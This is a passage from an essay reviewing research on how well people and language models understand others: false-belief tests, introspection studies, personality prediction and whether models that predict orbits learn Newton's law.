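|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three right. Asking worked far better than imagining, but those who had asked were hardly more confident than the rest. When people asked about only half of the statements, they improved only on that half. That is partly because the statements were chosen to be unrelated to each other, so one answer gave no clue to the next. (Relatives who have to guess a patient's medical wishes face the same problem with far more at stake.)

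Defenders of premise 4 have good replies. Exact matches are a harsh standard, since a person who predicts "agree" when the answer is "strongly agree" has not misunderstood much. Even when the couples in Eyal and colleagues' study predicted without asking their partners, their predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.50, where 1 is perfect. *Accuracy and Bias of Judgments in Romantic Relationships* distinguishes bias from tracking. Someone who rates all of a partner's qualities too highly can still know which ones are strongest, and the research it reviews finds that partners generally do. Gill and Swann (2004), in *On What It Means to Know Someone*, argue that people know each other well where their relationship requires it, so a husband may know when his wife wants to be left alone without knowing what she thinks about advertising.

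### Whether people know their own reasons

*Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people infer what others think, suggests that the most widely effective way to improve accuracy is to get the other person's own account instead. This works for opinions, which people can usually report. But premise 4 is about what makes people speak and act, and people may be wrong about their own causes for doing so.

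In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. About 40% of the 52 shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the one on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers mentioned things like the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

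Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using a theory of what would plausibly cause it, shared by most people around them, rather than by observing its causes. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Students read a job applicant's file, judged her, and reported how much each fact in it had influenced them. The researchers had varied the facts, so they could measure the real influences. The students' reports were mostly wrong, except about their judgments of her intelligence. The reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file and were only asked how such facts would affect someone's judgment.

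The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall got people to explain choices they hadn't made. In their 2005 experiment, 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, most explained their supposed choice as readily as they explained real ones. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In 2012 they reported the same effect for moral views. They secretly reversed two statements in a survey that people had filled in, and 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, often arguing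 for it.

A friend who relies on what a person says can be misled. If Theo asks Dana why she cancelled dinner and she says she was tired, he may repeat an explanation that she made up without realizing it. A language model can be misled in the same way, because it learns from text only what people say their reasons are.

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson argue that the shoppers couldn't be expected to report the effect of position, because researchers could see it only by comparing many people. In 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks added that position may not have influenced the choice directly. A shopper who works from left to right, and switches to the next pair if it seems at least as good as the best so far, will often end up with a pair on the right. She is still correct that she wasn't choosing by position. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can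 report quite reliably what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but are less reliable when someone asks them afterwards why they did something.

Choice blindness also depends on how researchers ask. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs in 2013, but in some trials an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without it. Someone who has just compared two similar strangers also has little reason to remember the choice, so failing to notice a swap is much less surprising than it would be for an important choice, such as whom to marry.

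The shoppers in the experiments may still have had reasons for their choices. A shopper may have preferred the last pair because it looked sheerer to her, even though it wasn't. But she can't know just by looking inward whether she would have preferred it in another position. A friend who wants to know why someone acted therefore has to compare that person's account with what they do on other occasions. This takes time and attention, and in the couple studies, more time together often made partners more confident without making them more accurate.

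### A theory, a simulation or a set of habits

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people understand each other. According to the theory view, people have an implicit theory of minds, made up of generalisations like "someone who wants a thing and believes that an action will get it will usually take that action". They apply it to others as an engineer applies a theory to a bridge. On this view, children build the theory from evidence or are born with part of it.

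According to the simulation view, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed from the 1980s, people use their own minds as a model of other people's. To predict what Dana will do after a cold reply, Theo imagines receiving one and notices what he feels like doing, so he doesn't need a theory of hurt feelings. But he has to leave out what is true only of him, and people often fail to do that. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues found that people start from their own view of a situation and then adjust it. They adjusted less when they were in a hurry and more when they were paid to be accurate.

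Starting from oneself works reasonably well for couples, who tend to have similar opinions. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Stephen Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other more accurately if they had simply given their own answers. Eyal and colleagues also found that deliberately imagining the other person's perspective doesn't help, which counts against the idea that simulation gives people special insight. This finding doesn't rule out that people simulate, because the participants who received no instructions may have been doing it already.

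Both views assume that people predict behaviour by working out what others believe and want. In her 2012 book *Do Apes Read Minds?*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that they usually don't need to. A diner expects the waiter to bring a menu because that is what waiters do, and Theo expects Dana to be ten minutes late because she always is. According to Andrews, people also predict from character traits, social norms, stereotypes and the situation, and think about beliefs and desires mostly to explain odd behaviour. Shannon Spaulding's *How We Understand Others* (2018) gives beliefs and desires a larger role. It argues, however, that stereotypes, group loyalties and the observer's own aims strongly affect which beliefs and desires people attribute to others. For example, someone who wants to finish a conversation quickly or feel superior may have little interest in being accurate.

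If Andrews is right, much of what friends know about each other consists of learned correlations. Theo knows that Dana tends to be late, just as the barista knows that the woman in the queue wants no milk, and neither needs to know why. Swann and Gill's random pairings fit this view, because they show how much general knowledge about young men and women helps someone predict a partner. Premise 4 would then be true mainly of exceptional moments, such as Ruth's request for whisky. Critics could accept that, because they expect a friend to differ from a predictor when someone says something novel. But they would have to give up the broader claim that friends understand each other while machines only learn correlations.

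### Facebook Likes against friends and spouses

A computer can use correlations alone to judge someone's personality more accurately than a friend can. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) showed this using data from 86,220 Facebook users. The users had filled in a 100-item questionnaire about their own Big Five traits, which personality researchers often use to describe people (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They had also shared their Likes, the pages on which they had clicked "Like".

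The computer model was a weighted sum. For each trait, it estimated a person's score as

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if the person liked a particular page and 0 otherwise. An algorithm chose the weights, the b's, that best predicted other users' questionnaire scores. Liking Salvador Dalí or meditation, for instance, raised the estimate for openness. Friends and relatives judged the same traits on a 10-item questionnaire.

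The computer's estimates correlated with people's own scores at 0.56, and the human judgments at 0.49. Squaring these correlations shows that the computer accounted for about 31% of the differences between people, and the human judges for about 24%. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed ten Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. An average user had about 227 Likes, so spouses were still slightly more accurate for most people.

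The comparison favoured the computer in some ways. It had been trained on thousands of people's answers to the same questionnaire it was predicting, while the friends had no such practice and filled in a shorter form. But the friends did about as well as people had in earlier studies. The computer's estimates also predicted drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' did, so its success didn't depend only on matching a questionnaire.

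The model had no information about why anyone likes Dalí. If a friend borrowed someone's phone and liked Dalí's page, the model's estimate of the owner's openness would rise even though the owner hadn't changed, a mistake no spouse would make. Since a system can beat most friends at this task using only correlations, success at it, by a machine or a friend, is poor evidence of understanding what makes a person act.

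### What language models can tell from a minute of talk

Unlike the Facebook model, which used nothing that people wrote, language models can judge personality from ordinary speech, without special training for it. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models transcripts of people saying whatever was on their minds or keeping a daily video diary. The models' scores agreed with people's own ratings at least as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the best agreement.

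In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people talked for about a minute a day, for two weeks or more, about the most significant event of their day. Six models from 2025, including GPT-5, rated them for problems such as anxiety, withdrawal and impulsiveness. The models' ratings correlated with people's ratings of themselves at 0.42 on average. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by others who know them.

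Both comparisons are indirect. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that Wright and colleagues did not test the models against the participants' own friends or families, so the friends in the comparison judged other people in other studies. The samples were also far smaller than the Facebook sample. Wright and colleagues' study had a little over 160 people.

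Results vary with the method and the material. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot that interviewed people directly reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with a questionnaire, depending on the trait. In *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews*, a smaller model trained on life-story interviews reached correlations above 0.40, and its scores were also related to ratings by people who knew the speakers. But *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation above 0.26 in interviews with 518 people. People may reveal less about their personality in some interviews than in others.

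Some of the models' success probably comes from information about people in general. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were better than most laypeople and most academic experts at predicting how answers to different personality questions go together across a population. A model that captures these patterns can infer a lot about someone from one remark about a party. Partners also use general knowledge about people, as Swann and Gill's random pairings showed.

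Five trait scores leave out most of what Theo knows about Dana. They describe how she tends to behave across many situations, but two people with the same scores may cancel dinner for opposite reasons. The scores don't include the friends who dropped her, what she has promised to whom, or what she is worried about this week. Ringwald and colleagues tested whether models could track changes from day to day, and the correlation with people's own reports dropped to 0.28. A minute of speech therefore gives some information about a person's ups and downs but leaves most of them unexplained. Theo can also ask Dana what is wrong, which Eyal and colleagues found to be the best method, and a chatbot can do the same if she is willing to tell it.

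Nearly all of these studies treat the person's own answers as correct. Suppose Dana describes herself as patient, but her husband disagrees because he has seen her get impatient waiting for a lift. He may be right, but he would score lower on this kind of test than a model that accepts what she writes about herself in her diary.

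## Language models on tests of false belief

Researchers usually have to rely on what people say to learn what they think. Made-up stories avoid this problem because they specify what each character has seen. In the best-known one, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Test-takers have to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

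The psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used this story in 1985, adapting a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published two years earlier. From about age four, most children say that Sally will look in the basket. Younger children tend to choose the box, where the marble really is.

What Sally saw determines what she believes, and her belief and her wish to have the marble determine where she looks. Her belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child who ignored Sally and just pointed at the marble would be right. Changing a detail tests whether someone is following the causal chain from what Sally saw to where she looks. If Sally watches Anne through the window, for example, she will look in the box instead.

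Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want "theory of mind". If the critics' third premise is right, a system that has learned only correlations will handle the familiar version of a false-belief story but fail when a new detail changes the answer.

### The dispute of 2023

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, who worked on the study of Facebook Likes, gave language models stories of this kind. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), GPT-3.5 solved 93% of them, about as many as a nine-year-old child. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

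The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." She can't see inside, so she expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. It also failed when Sam couldn't read the label.

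A later experiment suggests where the reasoning broke down. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story about the transparent container a little at a time. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it, an inference people make without noticing. The models therefore had trouble getting from what a person sees to what that person believes, and some of the knowledge they lacked was about plastic bags.

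Kosinski published a stricter version of his study in 2024, with 40 newly written tasks. To get credit for a task, a model had to solve the false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. The GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93% now solved 20% of the tasks. The newer GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-old children.

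In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, such as when a guest criticises some curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. GPT-4 usually gave no definite answer about whether the guest knew, but when the researchers asked which was more likely, it generally answered correctly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that many of the older tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data, and that it may have memorised their wording.

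### Altered and new stories since 2025

Newer models can handle most of Ullman's alterations. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on his principles, in case newer models had been trained on the originals. There were 14 stories, two for each of seven alterations. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which all produce a chain of reasoning before answering. Claude got full marks on ten stories and failed the other four.

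Those four belonged to two of Ullman's alterations, and the other models did badly on them too. GPT-5 got half marks on two of the four and none on the others. In both alterations, someone moves an object while its owner is out but leaves it in plain sight, either in a transparent container or on top of something, so the owner will see it on returning. For one story, in which the object is a flower, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the owner doesn't know about the move, called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look in the old place. This answer follows the usual pattern of such stories but overlooks that the flower is in plain sight. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this detail is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

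Claude's total fell from 10 points to 7 when its reasoning step was switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues conclude that training models to reason has made them more reliable at finding an answer they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of social reasoning.

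Harder tests involve beliefs about beliefs. A question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. This sounds as if it requires four layers of reasoning, but if all four watched the cake go into the fridge together, the answer is simply the fridge. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a better measure of difficulty. In a question about a chain of k people, let s₁ be the latest event that settles what Amy thinks, s₂ the latest event that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. The effective order of the question is the number of different events in this list:

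r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

For the cake in the fridge, r is 1. You et al. found that only three of the 120 four-layer questions in an existing test, Hi-ToM, had an effective order of four. High scores on such a test are weak evidence that a model can keep four perspectives apart.

They then wrote stories in which every layer depends on a different event. When GPT-6 Sol had to answer immediately, it got 92.0% of the one-layer questions right but only 32.5% of the four-layer ones. The average for four leading models fell from 73.5% on one layer to 20.0% on four. Letting the models reason first raised their four-layer average to 60.5%. People who couldn't reread the stories got only 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, so failing such questions is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand people.

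### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In the Sally-Anne test, asking where Sally will look covers the whole causal chain at once. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ask about the links separately. They collected 1,147 two-sentence stories set in supermarkets, hospitals, offices and other everyday places. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to know that nobody can see through a Pringles can. There are three questions:

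- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Suppose she paid. Was that reasonable?

The table shows how often five of the 21 models they tested answered correctly. Guessing would get 50% on each question.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
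| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that a character like her would act as if she knew. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is too low to come from guessing. It suggests that the model consistently made the mistake of judging Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would stay away because of the snake, although the neighbour doesn't know it is there.

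The judgment scores are harder to interpret than the behaviour scores because "Was that reasonable?" can also mean "Was that a good idea?", and buying mouldy crisps is not a good idea. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity.

Models often do better when reminded what a person knows. When Gu and colleagues included the model's own answer about what Mary knows in the next prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judgment. The reminder was less effective for Llama 3.1 405B, which reached only 25.8% on judgment. Claude could evidently use Mary's belief to predict her action, but often didn't unless the prompt stated that belief. People make similar mistakes, as when students in Savitsky and colleagues' experiment moved the toy mouse that their friend couldn't see.

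Some newer models still have this gap. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reports results on 594 SimpleToM questions that require applying a belief. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models of 2026, answered 31.0% correctly, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 55.4%. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna got 92.0% on similar questions from another test, BigToM, whose stories usually state outright what a character notices. The model seems to do much better when it doesn't have to infer this itself.

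In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) investigated whether models lack the ability to apply beliefs or have it and don't use it. They tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised its prediction score to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the ability was already there. Solved examples raised the prediction score to 66.0% but lowered the model's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had simply prompted the model to consider what a character knows, both scores should have gone up.

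Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models, but GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, still showed it.

### Predicting a move and making one

A model that correctly predicts someone's behaviour may not act on the prediction. In the position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that most tests measure only prediction.

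Their example is a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors that lasts 100 rounds, against an opponent who makes the same move every time. If that move is Rock, anyone who notices should play Paper from then on. The researchers measured how much a model lost by playing worse than that. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If r*ₜ is what the best player would earn in round t and rₜ is what the model earns, its average regret over T rounds is

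(1/T) Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves correctly, but its regret was 0.97, close to the average of 1 that comes from choosing moves at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models can do better. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival countries in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's next move. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Claude also exploited patterns in its opponents' behaviour, which Llama 2 failed to do. But its opponents were other language models, and regret can't be measured as it can in Rock, Paper, Scissors because nobody knows the best move in such a crisis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists the gap between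 knowing and doing among the main criticisms of tests for theory of mind.

The distinction matters more for an assistant's usefulness than for the critics' argument. If Theo knows that a cold reply will hurt Dana and sends one anyway, he may be unkind, but he understands her. Llama 2's case is different because its task was to win. If a player makes a correct prediction and has every reason to use it but doesn't, the prediction may have little connection with anything else the player does.

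### Copying activity from one story into another

A model that answers correctly may have followed what each character saw, recognised a famous story, or repeated the last object mentioned. To find out which, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues altered the models' internal computations while the models answered (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025).

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token, which researchers call its activity. Llama 3 70B, the main model in the study, has 80 layers. The central experiment goes like this:

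1. The model reads that Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".
2. It reads a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. Asked the same question, it answers "tea".
3. The researchers run the first story again. At one layer, they replace the activity at the last token before the answer with the activity from the same place in the second story. Then they let the model finish.

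If the copied activity represents the drink itself, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". It did when the researchers copied activity from the layers after 56. But when they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which isn't the correct answer in either story.

This happens because the activity at those layers represents a position in the story. The drink Carla knows about comes first in the second story, so the copied activity directs the model to the first drink. A few layers later, the model retrieves the drink in that position, which in the first story is beer.

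Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. As the model reads the story, it attaches a label to each drink that records which character and container the drink belongs to. When it reaches the question, it forms a matching label for Carla and the cup and uses that label to find the right drink.

The researchers also tested the link between seeing and believing. If Carla can't see Bob, the right answer to what she believes is in his bottle is "unknown". They copied in the model's internal activity for a sentence saying that she *can* see him, without changing the rest of the story. The model then named the drink. So inside the model, as in the Sally-Anne story, what a character can see affects the belief attributed to her.

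These experiments are interventions, like the coin toss that decided the tone of Dana's messages. They provide stronger evidence than correct answers do because the researchers predicted which wrong answer each change would produce. Someone who thinks the model only recognises familiar stories would have no reason to expect "beer". But the experiments used only stories that the model had already answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

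Altering a model's activity also gives stronger evidence than just reading information from it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A simple program could tell perfectly, from the activity at each colour word, whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But when the researchers altered the part of that activity that controls the answer, answers about reality changed almost as much as answers about Anna. The part that stores a colour evidently doesn't determine whether the colour belongs to Anna's belief or to reality.

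Steele and colleagues found two components where the model processes the question, one that selects Anna's version and another that selects reality. To check this, they took the belief component from a text about a different object of a different colour and inserted it into a question about the cup's real colour. The model switched to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup was, and never to the colour from the other text. When they removed the belief component from OLMo 2, a small open model, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

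Most of the models in these experiments had not gone through post-training, so learning to predict the next word was enough for them to distinguish what a character believes from what is true. *Mechanist* (2026) supports this with a different method. It identifies separate components for the model's own knowledge and for beliefs it attributes to others, and finds that they develop gradually during the first stage of training. This is direct evidence against the critics' first premise, at least if "only correlations" means that nothing inside a model represents what people believe.

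### One model of belief or many patterns

The evidence still fits two explanations. Language models may have a general model of belief that they use unevenly, or they may have learned many separate patterns that together look like such a model, much like the "motley mix" that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

Evidence from inside language models favours a general model of belief, within limits. The lookback works for different names, containers and drinks. The component that selects Anna's version also works when the text says that she "reckons" or "is convinced" that the cup is blue. The success of reminders also fits this reading, because a language model that can apply a belief when reminded must have some way of doing so.

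The mistakes are harder to explain if language models have a general understanding of belief. Anyone who understands that people form beliefs from what they see should handle a transparent box as easily as an open one. The models in Gu and colleagues' study were much better at predicting behaviour in stories about health products than in most other stories, although the reasoning is the same. Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training has made models pay closer attention when a story involves health. If so, the high scores on those stories have little to do with a better understanding of belief.

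The internal components may also do something more general than represent beliefs. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same kind of mechanism handles fiction, the past and situations that might have happened. It may therefore track what is true *according to* something, whether that is Anna, a novel or last year's timetable. This would still be a useful part of a model of belief, but it would leave out what is special about beliefs, which is that people act on them. The cup experiments don't test the link between belief and action, which is the link that fails in Mary's case.

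A decisive experiment would combine the two kinds of test. Researchers would look for the activity that represents Mary's ignorance of the mould and change it to represent her knowing about it. If the language model has a general model of belief, all three answers should change together. Mary would know about the mould, she would report it, and paying for the crisps would no longer be reasonable. Changing the same component should also have this effect in stories about snakes, second-hand cars and locked phones. If the language model has only separate patterns, the change might alter its answer about what Mary knows but not its prediction of her behaviour. Researchers would also have to change a different component for each kind of story.

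A study by You and colleagues did something similar with nested beliefs in two open models. When the models got a four-layer question wrong, their answer was often the right one to a question with fewer layers, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. This was true of 75% of one model's errors and 50% of the other's. Hiding paragraphs of the story confirmed that the models had usually relied on the evidence for the simpler question. They used the right kind of method but stopped too early, which is better explained by a general but limited ability than by a collection of memorised stories.

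People may not have a single, consistently applied model of belief either. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models and found that larger ones are more sensitive to what a character is likely to know. But what the models learned from the statistics of language did not fully account for people's answers to the same questions. People seem to use something else as well, though the study doesn't show what.

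All of these stories are about fictional strangers. To work out where Sally will look, a reader only needs to know what anyone would do after leaving a marble in a basket. A model that solves every such story has shown that it can apply general facts about how beliefs work, which are also most of what Dennett's rules about rational agents provide. Someone who knows Sally might answer differently. For example, if Anne has hidden Sally's marble in the box every day this week, Sally's brother will expect Sally to look there first.

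## Whether models that predict orbits and human choices have found the laws behind them

Researchers don't agree on a theory of how people form beliefs, so it is hard to check whether a language model that answers questions about Sally has found the right one. Planets make an easier test because physicists have known the law behind their orbits since 1687 and can look for it in a model that predicts orbits.

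In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very well, but they didn't explain why the orbits are ellipses, and they were no help with anything except orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation was. According to this law, the sun and a planet attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

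where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion, and so do the tides and the path of a cannonball. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where the law implied that an unseen planet must be pulling Uranus off course.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the laws Newton found to explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. Its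 predictions were very accurate for solar systems outside its training data. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task with very few examples. A model with few examples has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, called its inductive bias. If the model predicts orbits using masses, distances and forces, a few true forces should be enough for it to predict the rest. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the planets of our solar system and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

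They then repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted the model's predicted forces. In five random samples, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the sun's mass. When Vafa and colleagues instead gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple statistical method, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times. They concluded that the model relies on piecemeal rules of thumb that work for orbits but not for forces.

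A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no model could infer the force on a planet from its orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by adding two true force values from each test system to the training examples. The five formulas don't prove that the model applied a different law to each sample. Each sample consisted of 1,000 random points from the same set of systems, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits the model's predictions. Even then, the model would not have applied Newton's law.

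Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included a great deal about gravity. They gave each model a planet's path with ten of 450 force values filled in and asked it to supply the rest, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. A model can evidently have Newton's law in its training text and still not recognise a case of it, though the test covered only five solar systems.

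### Whether the test destroyed what it was looking for

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may erase knowledge the model had. To test this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They left the trained model unchanged and fitted a simple linear formula to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of systems outside the range of the training data, the readings correlated with the true forces at 0.91. The same kind of formula applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the model's own computation. When they instead fine-tuned the model as Vafa and colleagues had, its predicted forces correlated with the true ones at 0.05.

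Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the model's record of speed and distance but not its record of mass. They blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which they say every sun had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one sun. It fits the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues report giving its suns masses from 0.5 to 5 times that of ours.

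Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had failed to learn how a supernova develops. The model then seemed to have already learned a good deal about the supernova's energy, but it had picked up the answer during fine-tuning.

Their own method has two weaknesses. The force readings were still off by about 25% on average, and the formula they extracted from those readings had a leftover term in addition to 1/r². More importantly, reading a quantity from a model doesn't show that the model uses it, as Steele and colleagues found with Anna's cup. Nobody in this dispute has yet altered the orbit model's internal representation of force to see whether the predicted path of the planet changes.

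### Making the model learn forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training instead of the test. They found that dividing space into 7,000 bins had made the task harder. Each bin starts with a random code, so the model begins with no information about which bins are close together. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, Vafa and colleagues' model had only a blurred map of space. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its mistakes.

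These changes produced a model that predicted well, but it had learned ellipses. The size and shape of the orbit could be read almost perfectly from its activity, while the force could be read less precisely. To get the force, Liu and colleagues had to limit how far back the model could look. If Δt is a short time between observations, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

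where a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model that sees a hundred past positions can fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve. A model that sees only two can't fit an ellipse that way, so it has to work out the acceleration. When Liu and colleagues cut the model's view to two positions, the force became readable with near-perfect precision, and the shape of the ellipse became less so.

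This works partly because all the suns in their simulation had the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in Vafa and colleagues' data, the model would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly the sun pulls. The researchers also had to know Newtonian mechanics to choose the right restriction. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the law, but not that one would discover an unknown law by itself.

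The model that had learned Kepler's ellipses made better predictions than the other model because it used more of the past, so noise in any one position affected it less. Sutskever's case for prediction assumes that a model eventually has to find what produces the data in order to improve, but improving on this data didn't require that. In both simulations each planet responds only to its sun, so every orbit is an ellipse. A system in which one planet pulls another off course, as Neptune does Uranus, would have exposed the difference between the two models.

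### What the Othello model needed to know

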